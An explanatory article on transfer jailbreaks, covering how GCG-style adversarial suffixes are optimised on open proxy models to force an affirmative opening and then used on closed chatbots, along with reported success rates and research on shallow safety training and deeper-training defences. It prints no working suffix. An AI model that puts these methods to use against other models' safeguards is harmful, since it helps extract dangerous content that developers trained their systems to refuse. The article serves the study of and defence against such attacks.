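# Transfer of jailbreak attacks from open proxy models to aligned target models

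## What is a transfer jailbreak?

A transfer jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker develops on one language model and then uses on another, to try to make it comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker can download and inspect the first model. The second is usually a commercial chatbot, which the attacker can reach only by sending it messages.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open models to find strings of characters that, when added to the end of harmful requests, got answers from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and (much less often) Anthropic's Claude that those systems would normally have refused. It is not obvious that such strings should work on another model, because the attacker never sees the target model's inner workings, and a different company may have trained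 it on different data.

### How a text predictor learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of single steps. For an input $x$ and a reply of $H$ tokens,

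$$p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36.

A model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other text. Whether it refuses depends on whether the input makes the opening words of a refusal more probable than the opening words of an answer. In a chat product, the developer's software surrounds the user's message with standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers that separate the speakers, and the model receives all of this as input. The attacker, like any user, controls only the message.

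In pre-training, developers train a language model on large amounts of raw internet text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next token better. This does not give the model a habit of refusing. Refusals come from safety fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that takes two main forms.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on better data. People write or collect good example answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests, and training makes those answers more probable. Because the model learns by imitating good replies, bad replies become less likely only as a side effect.

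Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements about which of two or more answers is better, so the model learns from the worse answers too. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the pairs directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation.

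Neither method reliably removes what the model learned in pre-training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can target this later training to recover harmful capabilities. Often the model still has the knowledge and has only become less likely to output it, and a different input can make that output likely again.

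### The attacker's situation

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's own user to circumvent restrictions on the model's outputs, such as refusals. The jailbreaks that matter most here use an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a search program finds and the attacker adds after the unchanged request. The suffix often reads as gibberish because the search selects for its effect on the model, not for its meaning. A suffix that works on many requests is called universal.

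How an attacker finds such a string depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can guide the search with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a given part of the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a grey-box attacker in between, who sees the probabilities of individual tokens but has neither weights nor gradients.

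The best tools for finding jailbreaks need gradients, which companies do not release for their closed commercial models. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead searches for a jailbreak on an open model, called the proxy (or surrogate in many papers), and uses it against the commercial model, called the target. The non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Its entry *Create Proxy AI Model* describes the proxy as a way to simulate complete access to the target while fully offline.

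The attack then runs in this order:

1. The attacker picks one or more open models and a set of requests that they refuse.
2. A search program tries changes to the suffix, guided by the proxy's gradients, until the proxy is likely to begin a compliant answer. The 2023 method for this is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.
3. The attacker pastes the finished text into the target's ordinary chat window or programming interface.
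4. A person, a rule or another model judges whether the reply is harmful.

The attacker transfers only text from the proxy models to the target, which may split the same characters into different tokens. The attacker hopes the proxies are, in the words of MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, "close enough to the target model" for the attack to generalise.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) formally defines transfer using an original model, a new model and a fixed criterion for what counts as a jailbreak, such as a safety classifier or a human reader. A prompt optimised on the original model transfers if it induces harmful behaviour in the new one. The prompt must cause the behaviour, because some targets would have answered the request anyway. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried GCG prompts on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and got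 a harmful answer to 99% of 100 requests within 15 tries each. The same requests with no attack attached succeeded 56% of the time, so the GCG suffixes can account for less than half of the successes.

### Attacks that look similar

Most jailbreaks that circulate online are hand-written. A person thinks up a scenario, such as a role-play in which the chatbot has no rules, or translates the request into a language that the safety training barely covered. These prompts may well work on several models, but nobody optimised them on a proxy, and a model's resistance to hand-written prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to optimised ones, or vice versa. Luo and Han found that three well-known persona prompts never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, while GCG prompts succeeded on 15% of requests. A fixed template that disguises the request inside a structured format succeeded on 98%, but it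 had 36 tries per request, compared with 15 for GCG.

Other attacks use the target's answers to improve the prompt. Typically, one language model writes a candidate prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model revises the prompt. This loop needs no gradients, but it does need many messages to the target, which the company running the target can count, log and cut off. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the prompt is finished. Attackers can also combine the two approaches. They can test a transferred prompt on the target and use the results to guide further work on the proxy, or, as in MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication*, first collect many of the target's answers and train a proxy to mimic them.

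An attacker with an open model could also change the model instead of the prompt. A little extra training on compliant answers can remove the model's refusals, a method NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This produces a compliant copy with the open model's abilities, but it does not affect any other system. A transfer attack changes no weights and targets a model whose weights the attacker does not have, and that model may be far more capable than the proxy.

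### From misread images to misled chatbots

Transfer is older than chatbots, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trace it back to work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture it had previously classified correctly by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. Each one might have exploited only a quirk of how one network was trained, so the researchers tested the pictures on other networks.

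In their cleanest test, which used handwritten digits, transfer was partial and weaker between networks that shared no training data. They split 60,000 training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Then they distorted test images until one network misread all of them. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half, misread 26.2% of these images, and a network trained on the other half misread 5.9%. Random noise of the same size caused errors of about 2.5%, so the 5.9% reflects a real but small effect. When they enlarged the distortions by about 40% on average, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused errors of less than 3%.

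Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that transfer does not require two neural networks. They made adversarial images of digits against logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and tested them on other kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. Neural networks were the most resistant targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the model used to make the images.

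The same paper used transfer to attack commercial services. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms train digit classifiers, then attacked them without access to their internals. Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the adversarial images, and Google's misread 88.94%. Later retellings tend to omit that Papernot and colleagues first sent each service 800 queries and used the replies to train their substitute model. By present standards this is a hybrid attack, so the results are weaker evidence of what an attacker can do with a ready-made open model.

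Attacks on text came next and were harder, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole token. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to choose replacement tokens and found short "triggers" that pushed a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompanied. In one experiment, they searched for single-word triggers on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on a third model not used in the search. On sentence pairs where the correct answer was yes, the third model's accuracy fell from 90.88% to about 1% or lower. All three models had learned from the same dataset, in which certain words appeared so often with one label that the models had come to rely on them, and the triggers matched these flaws.

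Wallace and colleagues' result on text generation is the closest precedent for the transfer jailbreak. They searched for a trigger on the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, with 117 million weights. The trigger made the model produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples, and the same trigger did so in 58% of samples on the version with 345 million weights. But the two models were closely related, and neither had been trained to refuse. The trigger only had to steer a model towards one of the many kinds of text it could already produce, whereas the 2023 suffixes had to work on models whose developers had deliberately trained them not to produce such text.

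### Why defenders care

A company that keeps its model's weights secret prevents attackers from computing gradients on the model or retraining it on their own machines to remove its refusals. The company can also hide token probabilities or limit messages per user, both of which NIST lists as possible defences. But these measures protect only the target, and in a transfer attack the attacker does the most compute-intensive work on a proxy model, using their own hardware. NIST concludes that open-weight models can serve as a route to attacks on closed ones. The safety of a closed model therefore depends partly on which models other organisations release, and its developer has no control over that.

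Once someone with some skill and computing power finds a universal suffix, anyone can copy and paste it. Zou and colleagues showed their findings to the affected companies before publication and expected some of the exact strings to stop working soon. They were less hopeful about the underlying weakness, since an automated method can produce virtually unlimited new strings.

How much protection secrecy still gives has to be measured, and attack success rates vary widely between targets. In Luo and Han's tests, the GCG prompts succeeded on every request against Vicuna, an open model of the kind that served as a proxy in 2023. Against GPT-4o they succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 7% for the plain requests. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded on 2%, compared with 5% for the plain requests.

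## How is an adversarial prompt optimised on a proxy model?

To guide the search for a suffix, Zou and colleagues scored each candidate by how probable it made an affirmative opening on the proxy model, with higher probabilities scoring better. An affirmative opening is the first words of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They targeted only the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

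### Scoring a suffix

The score takes the form of a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = -\log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, including the request and the suffix, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when the opening is certain and grows without limit as the opening becomes less likely. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token.

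Take a harmless case with invented numbers. A developer has trained a model to decline requests for poems, and the chosen opening has three tokens: "Here", "you" and "go". With some starting suffix, their probabilities are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95. The last two are high because the model computes each one as if the earlier tokens were already in place, and after "Here you" the word "go" is an easy guess. The loss is

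$$-\log 0.01 - \log 0.9 - \log 0.95 \approx 4.605 + 0.105 + 0.051 \approx 4.76.$$

Suppose a different suffix raises only the first token's probability, from 0.01 to 0.6. The loss falls to about 0.67, and the chance of getting the full opening rises from under 1% to 51%. If the suffix had instead made the other two tokens certain, the loss would still have been about 4.61. In this example, both the loss and the chance of getting the full opening depend almost entirely on the first token, where the model starts either to answer or to refuse.

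This kind of score takes little compute because a model can score a whole opening in a single run, whereas checking a finished answer means generating it token by token (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). However, a low total loss can hide a failure at the start. If the first token has a probability of 0.3 and the others are certain, the loss is only 1.2, yet the model is more likely than not to begin in some other way. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that when suffixes failed despite a low loss, the first token had a much higher loss than the rest and the model tended to open with a refusal.

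The search changes only the tokens of the suffix. The request, the opening, the system prompt, the speaker markers and the model's weights stay fixed. Ordinary training keeps the text fixed and changes the weights, but both processes use gradients to work out which change would help.

### Why text is hard to search

An attacker who optimises an image can follow the gradient directly, in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used this method to attack open chatbots that accept images. Every attempt produced the toxic text they had chosen, on all four model versions they attacked.

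Text cannot be changed in small steps of this kind, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The model does convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to build attacks by adjusting those numbers. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so they cannot be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

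The program cannot try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token suffixes. Even if it tried only those that differ from the current suffix in a single token, it would have to run the model about 320,000 times to make one change.

### How gradients suggest replacements

The solution to this problem predates chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) fooled a program that sorted news stories by topic by changing single characters. In one example, replacing the final "d" of "mood" with a "P" in a story about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, made the program move the story from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

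To find such changes without trying them all, Ebrahimi and colleagues represented each character as a one-hot vector. This has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet (or, for a language model, every token in the vocabulary), with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up a token's embedding in a table, as a language model normally does, has no gradient, whereas multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and does have a gradient.

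That gradient contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Write $g_a$ for the number belonging to the current token and $g_b$ for the number belonging to a possible replacement. Then

$$\text{estimated change in loss} = g_b - g_a.$$

Suppose a position in the text holds "blue", which has a gradient entry of 0.2, while "red" has −0.5 and "green" has 0.9. Subtracting the entry for "blue" gives an estimate that "red" would lower the loss by 0.7 and "green" would raise it by 0.7. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this arithmetic to find replacements that raised the loss on the correct topic, and a jailbreak search uses it to find replacements that lower the loss on the desired opening of the reply. The program can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position from one forward run of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradients.

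The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, as if a token could become 1% "red" and 99% "blue". The estimate for a full replacement relies on the effect growing at the same rate up to 100%. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that such approximations get less accurate as the change gets larger, and replacing a whole token is a large change.

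Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough the estimates are when the same kind of search is used to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. The shortlisted replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranking by estimate, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimates also missed many good replacements. They may be more or less noisy when the goal is an affirmative opening, but Zou and colleagues also describe their gradients as highly noisy.

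### From a shortlist to a search

Because the gradient gives only a rough estimate of how well a token will work, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it only to shortlist promising tokens for one position. The method then ran the model on each shortlisted version to get its true score, and kept the best. The aim was to find out what language models had learned in pre-training. With a prompt chosen this way, RoBERTa, a 2019 model, could tell positive from negative film reviews with 91% accuracy, although nobody had trained it for that task. Some of the best prompts were strings of unrelated words that no person would have thought of.

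GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a small modification of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements for it, while GCG shortlists replacements for every position in the suffix. GCG then tests a random sample of these single-token replacements, keeps the one that gives the lowest true loss, and repeats the process with fresh gradients. The method is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time, and "greedy" because it takes the best change it finds at each step without looking further ahead.

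Zou and colleagues call the difference from AutoPrompt seemingly minor, but found it had a surprisingly large effect when both methods ran the same number of exact tests. One likely reason is that the most useful change may be at any position, so a method that commits to one position beforehand often has only poor options.

A greedy search can get stuck at a suffix that no single replacement improves, even though a much better one exists. The result also depends on chance, because the program tests a random selection of replacements. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. An attack may therefore fail because of the search rather than the model.

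### The failure that came just before

Carlini and colleagues focused on this question in June 2023, shortly before GCG appeared. They used the two strongest search methods they knew of, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chat models produce short toxic phrases in the middle of ordinary conversations. ARCA, developed by Jones and colleagues, averages gradients taken at several random tokens to get a better estimate. GBDA optimises continuous probabilities over tokens, then converts the result to text.

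When the adversarial tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. It succeeded in 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to behave well. GBDA's success rates on the same three models were 16%, 10% and 1%. The low rates on Vicuna could be read as evidence that fine-tuning had made it robust.

To test that conclusion, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions. For example, a language model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" the most likely next token is a closing bracket. By a brute-force search over short sequences on GPT-2, they found many such cases, in which some preceding text made the model produce a rare token. On these puzzles, the search methods ARCA and GBDA solved 11.1% and 3.1% respectively. Even with ten times as many tokens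 as the known solution needed, ARCA solved only 30.6%.

So the methods were missing solutions known to exist, and their failure on Vicuna proved little about Vicuna. For this reason, and because the image attacks had worked so easily, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search might succeed against models with safety training. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GCG paper, which soon confirmed this.

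GCG uses little that was new, so Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had managed this before. They suspect that earlier researchers were mostly trying to fool classifiers. Those attacks have to preserve the text's meaning, because it isn't interesting if a classifier's output changes when the text becomes gibberish. This restriction, which doesn't apply to jailbreak suffixes, leaves few options. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar words, they could fool a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

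### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix optimised for one request on one proxy may depend on details of both. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised a single suffix for many requests and more than one model at once, by adding up the losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{m} \sum_{j} -\log p_m(\text{opening}_j \mid \text{request}_j, \text{suffix}).$$

Here $m$ runs over the proxy models and $j$ over the requests. The opening restates the request, so it differs for each one, but the suffix is the same for all requests and models. The program sums the gradients to make the shortlist and sums the losses to choose from it.

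The sum penalises a suffix that works very well for one request or proxy and badly for another. Suppose suffix A has a loss of 0.1 on one model and 5.0 on a second, while suffix B has 0.8 and 0.9. A is better on the first model, but its total loss is 5.1 and B's is 1.7, so the search keeps B. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and a product is small if any factor is close to zero. A suffix can therefore reach a low total loss only if it makes the opening reasonably likely for every request on every proxy. This makes the suffix less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one proxy, although the proxies may share peculiarities that the target does not have.

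Adding gradients from several proxies is simple only if the proxies share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and numbers them. Two versions of Vicuna have the same vocabulary, so the thousandth entry in each gradient refers to the same token, and the program can add the two lists entry by entry. If the tokenizers differ, the lists can have different lengths, the thousandth entries refer to different tokens, and a word that is one token for one model may be three for the other. The sum is then meaningless. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes this as a severe limit on how varied a group of proxies can be for gradient-based attacks. The target can have a different tokenizer because it receives only the finished text.

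A suffix optimised for a single request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) combined 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised on Gemma 2 2B for one request, with 741 harmful instructions. Most of the suffixes also worked on some instructions other than their own, although the threshold for counting a suffix as universal was low, at 2% of the instructions. So a suffix acts, to some extent, on how the model treats harmful requests in general. Summing the loss over many requests selects for suffixes that do this much more reliably.

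### Results on the models used for the search

Before trying their suffixes on other models, Zou and colleagues measured how well GCG worked on the models used to optimise them. They compiled a benchmark, AdvBench, of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the harder test, a model had to output a particular harmful string word for word. In the other tests, any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counted as a success. They tested Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which each have about seven billion weights.

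| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 25% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 3% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Vicuna-7B | 99% | 95% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 45% |
| One universal suffix, on new requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One universal suffix, on new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 35% |

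GBDA and a similar method, PEZ, did not elicit a single exact string from either model. For the universal test, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others that were not used in the search. The high success rates on those new requests show that the suffix generalised beyond the 25 it was optimised on.

AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG on Vicuna when any compliant answer counted as a success, because Vicuna was easy to attack once the search method was good enough. GCG's advantage appears mainly on Llama-2 and in the exact-string test. Oddly, the universal suffix beat the suffixes optimised for individual requests on Llama-2, by 84% to 56%. A possible explanation is that a suffix tuned to one request can lower the loss on one particular opening without making the model more willing to answer, and that this is harder to do for 25 requests at once.

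Later measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat were lower. *HarmBench* (2024), a standardised comparison of attacks and defences that used a trained classifier as judge, tested GCG with a separate suffix for each request. The attack succeeded on 31.8% of requests, and on 30.2% for the 13-billion-weight version. Liao and Sun got 20% with the standard method on 30 AdvBench requests, counting a success only if two automatic judges agreed, and a universal suffix did little better, at 23%. These experiments differ in their requests, judges and search effort, so the original figures for Llama-2 are better read as results from one set-up than as a fixed property of the model. Safety training did not stop the attack in any of them.

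Results vary even more on newer open models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three of them, with GPT-4o as judge. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, since larger models may have a more complicated optimisation landscape. But the three models come from different companies and had different safety training, and *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within model families. Tan and colleagues also kept the search small to save computing time. As with Vicuna in June 2023, a low success rate might mean that the model is robust or that the search was too weak.

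Researchers have since found other ways to produce suffixes. Liao and Sun trained a language model to write them directly, and it succeeded on nearly 100% of test requests on both Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat when allowed about 200 suffixes per request. Nurlanov and colleagues searched for suffixes without using gradients. The basic form of their method had a 42% success rate on Llama-2, compared with 45% for GCG with the same amount of computation.

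## Why does the search aim only at an affirmative opening?

The loss in a GCG search covers only the first words of a reply, although the attacker wants a complete harmful answer. The affirmative opening is therefore a proxy objective, an easily computed goal that stands in for the real one. Zou and colleagues decided against the more obvious target, a full harmful answer written in advance, for two reasons. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and a given model may be much less likely to produce the attacker's version than others that would serve equally well. A written answer also fits only one request, while a universal suffix has to work on many.

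An affirmative opening only restates the request, so an attacker can write one without knowing the answer. Zou and colleagues expected the model to go on to give the answer once a suffix had put it into a "state" in which agreeing was its most likely response.

The opening can also be too short. Earlier image attacks on chatbots often succeeded by targeting only the first token, but Zou and colleagues thought this was risky in text. A suffix could make "Sure" very likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. An opening that repeats the request makes this less likely.

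### The argument for transfer

None of this explains why the same goal should suit a model that played no part in the search. Later research supplies the pieces of an argument:

1. A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, including the earlier tokens of its own reply.
2. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.
3. Models trained on similar text share the habit of finishing what they have begun.

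If all three statements are true, a suffix only has to make the target model begin with a few affirmative words, and habits from pre-training will lead it to complete the answer.

A language model computes the next token in the same way whether it chose the earlier words of the reply or somebody else inserted them. Some developers' interfaces let users write the first words of the model's reply, which researchers call prefilling. People using an ordinary chat window usually cannot do this, but a suffix that makes the same words very likely should have a similar effect. Experiments are needed to measure how much the opening then affects the rest of the reply.

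### How deep safety training goes

The main evidence for the second statement comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). They compared two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models, which had only been pre-trained. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At each token of an answer, they gave both versions of a model the request and the answer up to that point, and compared the probabilities the two versions computed for the next token.

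Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two versions agree exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The chat model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.34. If the two models give 0.55 and 0.45 against 0.5 and 0.5 at a later position, it is only about 0.005.

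In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its next words much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The measure reflects every difference between the two versions, including changes in tone, so the large early gap may not be entirely about safety.

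Qi and colleagues also tested the importance of the opening directly by giving base models the first words of a refusal and letting them continue. Without these words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With them, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the wording. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from their training text that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so a few opening words were enough to produce most of the behaviour that safety training is meant to create.

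In the other experiment, Qi and colleagues tested the opposite case by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused almost every request when asked directly. The model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, and 57.0% after forty. The opening clearly has a large effect on the outcome but does not settle it, since the model still avoided harmful content in over 40% of cases after forty tokens.

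In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a November 2026 report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found the same dependence on the opening in a much newer model. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests for harmful help but complied with most of them once the opening of its reply had been supplied.

### Why training stops near the surface

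Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally start to explain something dangerous and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward is based on replies the model itself generates. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would come next.

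A model can give a whole harmful answer a low probability and still be likely to continue that answer once it has begun. If training reduces the first token's probability to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if every later token remains certain given the tokens before it. The model would then appear perfectly safe in a test that consists only of harmful questions.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.98. A base model is bad at starting refusals but good at continuing them, so almost all of the learning happens at the start.

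Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of each later token, but the average probabilities they measured levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but would still leave a good deal of learning signal at later positions. The proof is therefore best read as showing the direction of the effect, not its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that early tokens get stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction.

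### Training models to refuse later

If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the model saw up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by an abrupt refusal, a sequence that rarely occurs in natural text. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful.

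| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The gap between the retrained model and the base model also became much larger at later positions, as intended. Retraining made the model only slightly less useful, with its win rate falling from 51.8% to 49.5% on a standard test that compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

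The training almost eliminated the effect of a supplied opening, but GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. This suggests that GCG does more than get a model past its first few words. A likely reason for the difference is that a supplied opening has served its purpose once the model starts writing, while a suffix stays in the input and can affect every token of the reply. Lyu and colleagues separately found that training a model to recover from a bad start does not fully protect it, because a reply can still turn harmful later.

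More recent work suggests that shallowness results from particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard DPO still had some effect that far into an answer, so the word "mostly" in the second statement is accurate.

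*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before replying. The effect of training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the point where the model committed to a decision, after which the trained and untrained versions gradually converged. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so there was still a decisive point, though it was no longer the first word.

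A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of its answers and examined the model's internal activations there. The longer the answers went on, the easier it became to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker in the activations at the answer's ordinary words. In such cases the information is present in the model, but training has not taught the model to use it to stop.

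### Do different models share the habit?

The third statement has less direct evidence, but the available evidence supports it. The Llama and Gemma base models come from different companies, and both usually continued a refusal when given the start of one. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar check on two generations of Llama, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high, for both refusals and harmful answers.

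Other models are probably similar, because almost all written text is consistent. A recipe that begins with a list of ingredients, for example, usually goes on to a method. Gupta and colleagues argue more generally that networks trained on similar data with similar goals learn similar mappings from inputs to outputs. But all of these measurements come from small open models. Outsiders cannot repeat them on a commercial model whose base version is secret, and its developer may have trained it to stop partway through an answer.

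The argument is also incomplete, because the three statements explain what is likely to happen after a target model has begun to comply, but not why a string of tokens tuned on Vicuna should make a different model begin to comply. The models' shared tendency to finish answers makes transfer easier, since the suffix has to influence only a few words rather than a few hundred, but it still has to influence those few words in a model it was not tuned on.

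### Competing objectives

A year before Qi and colleagues' work, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) suggested why a safety-trained model can be steered into an affirmative opening. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but Wei and colleagues argue that many jailbreaks work by making them conflict, so that refusing would go against the other two goals.

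In the simplest example, an attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless, cheerful phrase. Instruction training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions like this one. A refusal would be an odd continuation of that phrase, so the habits learned in pre-training make the model more likely to give an answer its developer did not want.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of a required opening on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model complied with one request when asked directly, seven when told to begin with the cheerful opening, and two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Another attack, which set rules excluding the usual phrases of a refusal, succeeded on eight requests. It succeeded on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies. The altered prompts were about as long and strange as the originals, so these controls show that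 the content of the instruction made the difference. However, the numbers are small, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted the cheerful opening on all 32 requests.

Zou and colleagues also tried asking directly for an affirmative opening, as a comparison for their suffixes. On 388 harmful requests, this raised compliance from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, and had no effect on two versions of Claude or on Google's PaLM 2. Asking directly is therefore a weak attack, and developers can train models to ignore such instructions. A search has far more options because it can use any string that makes the opening likely.

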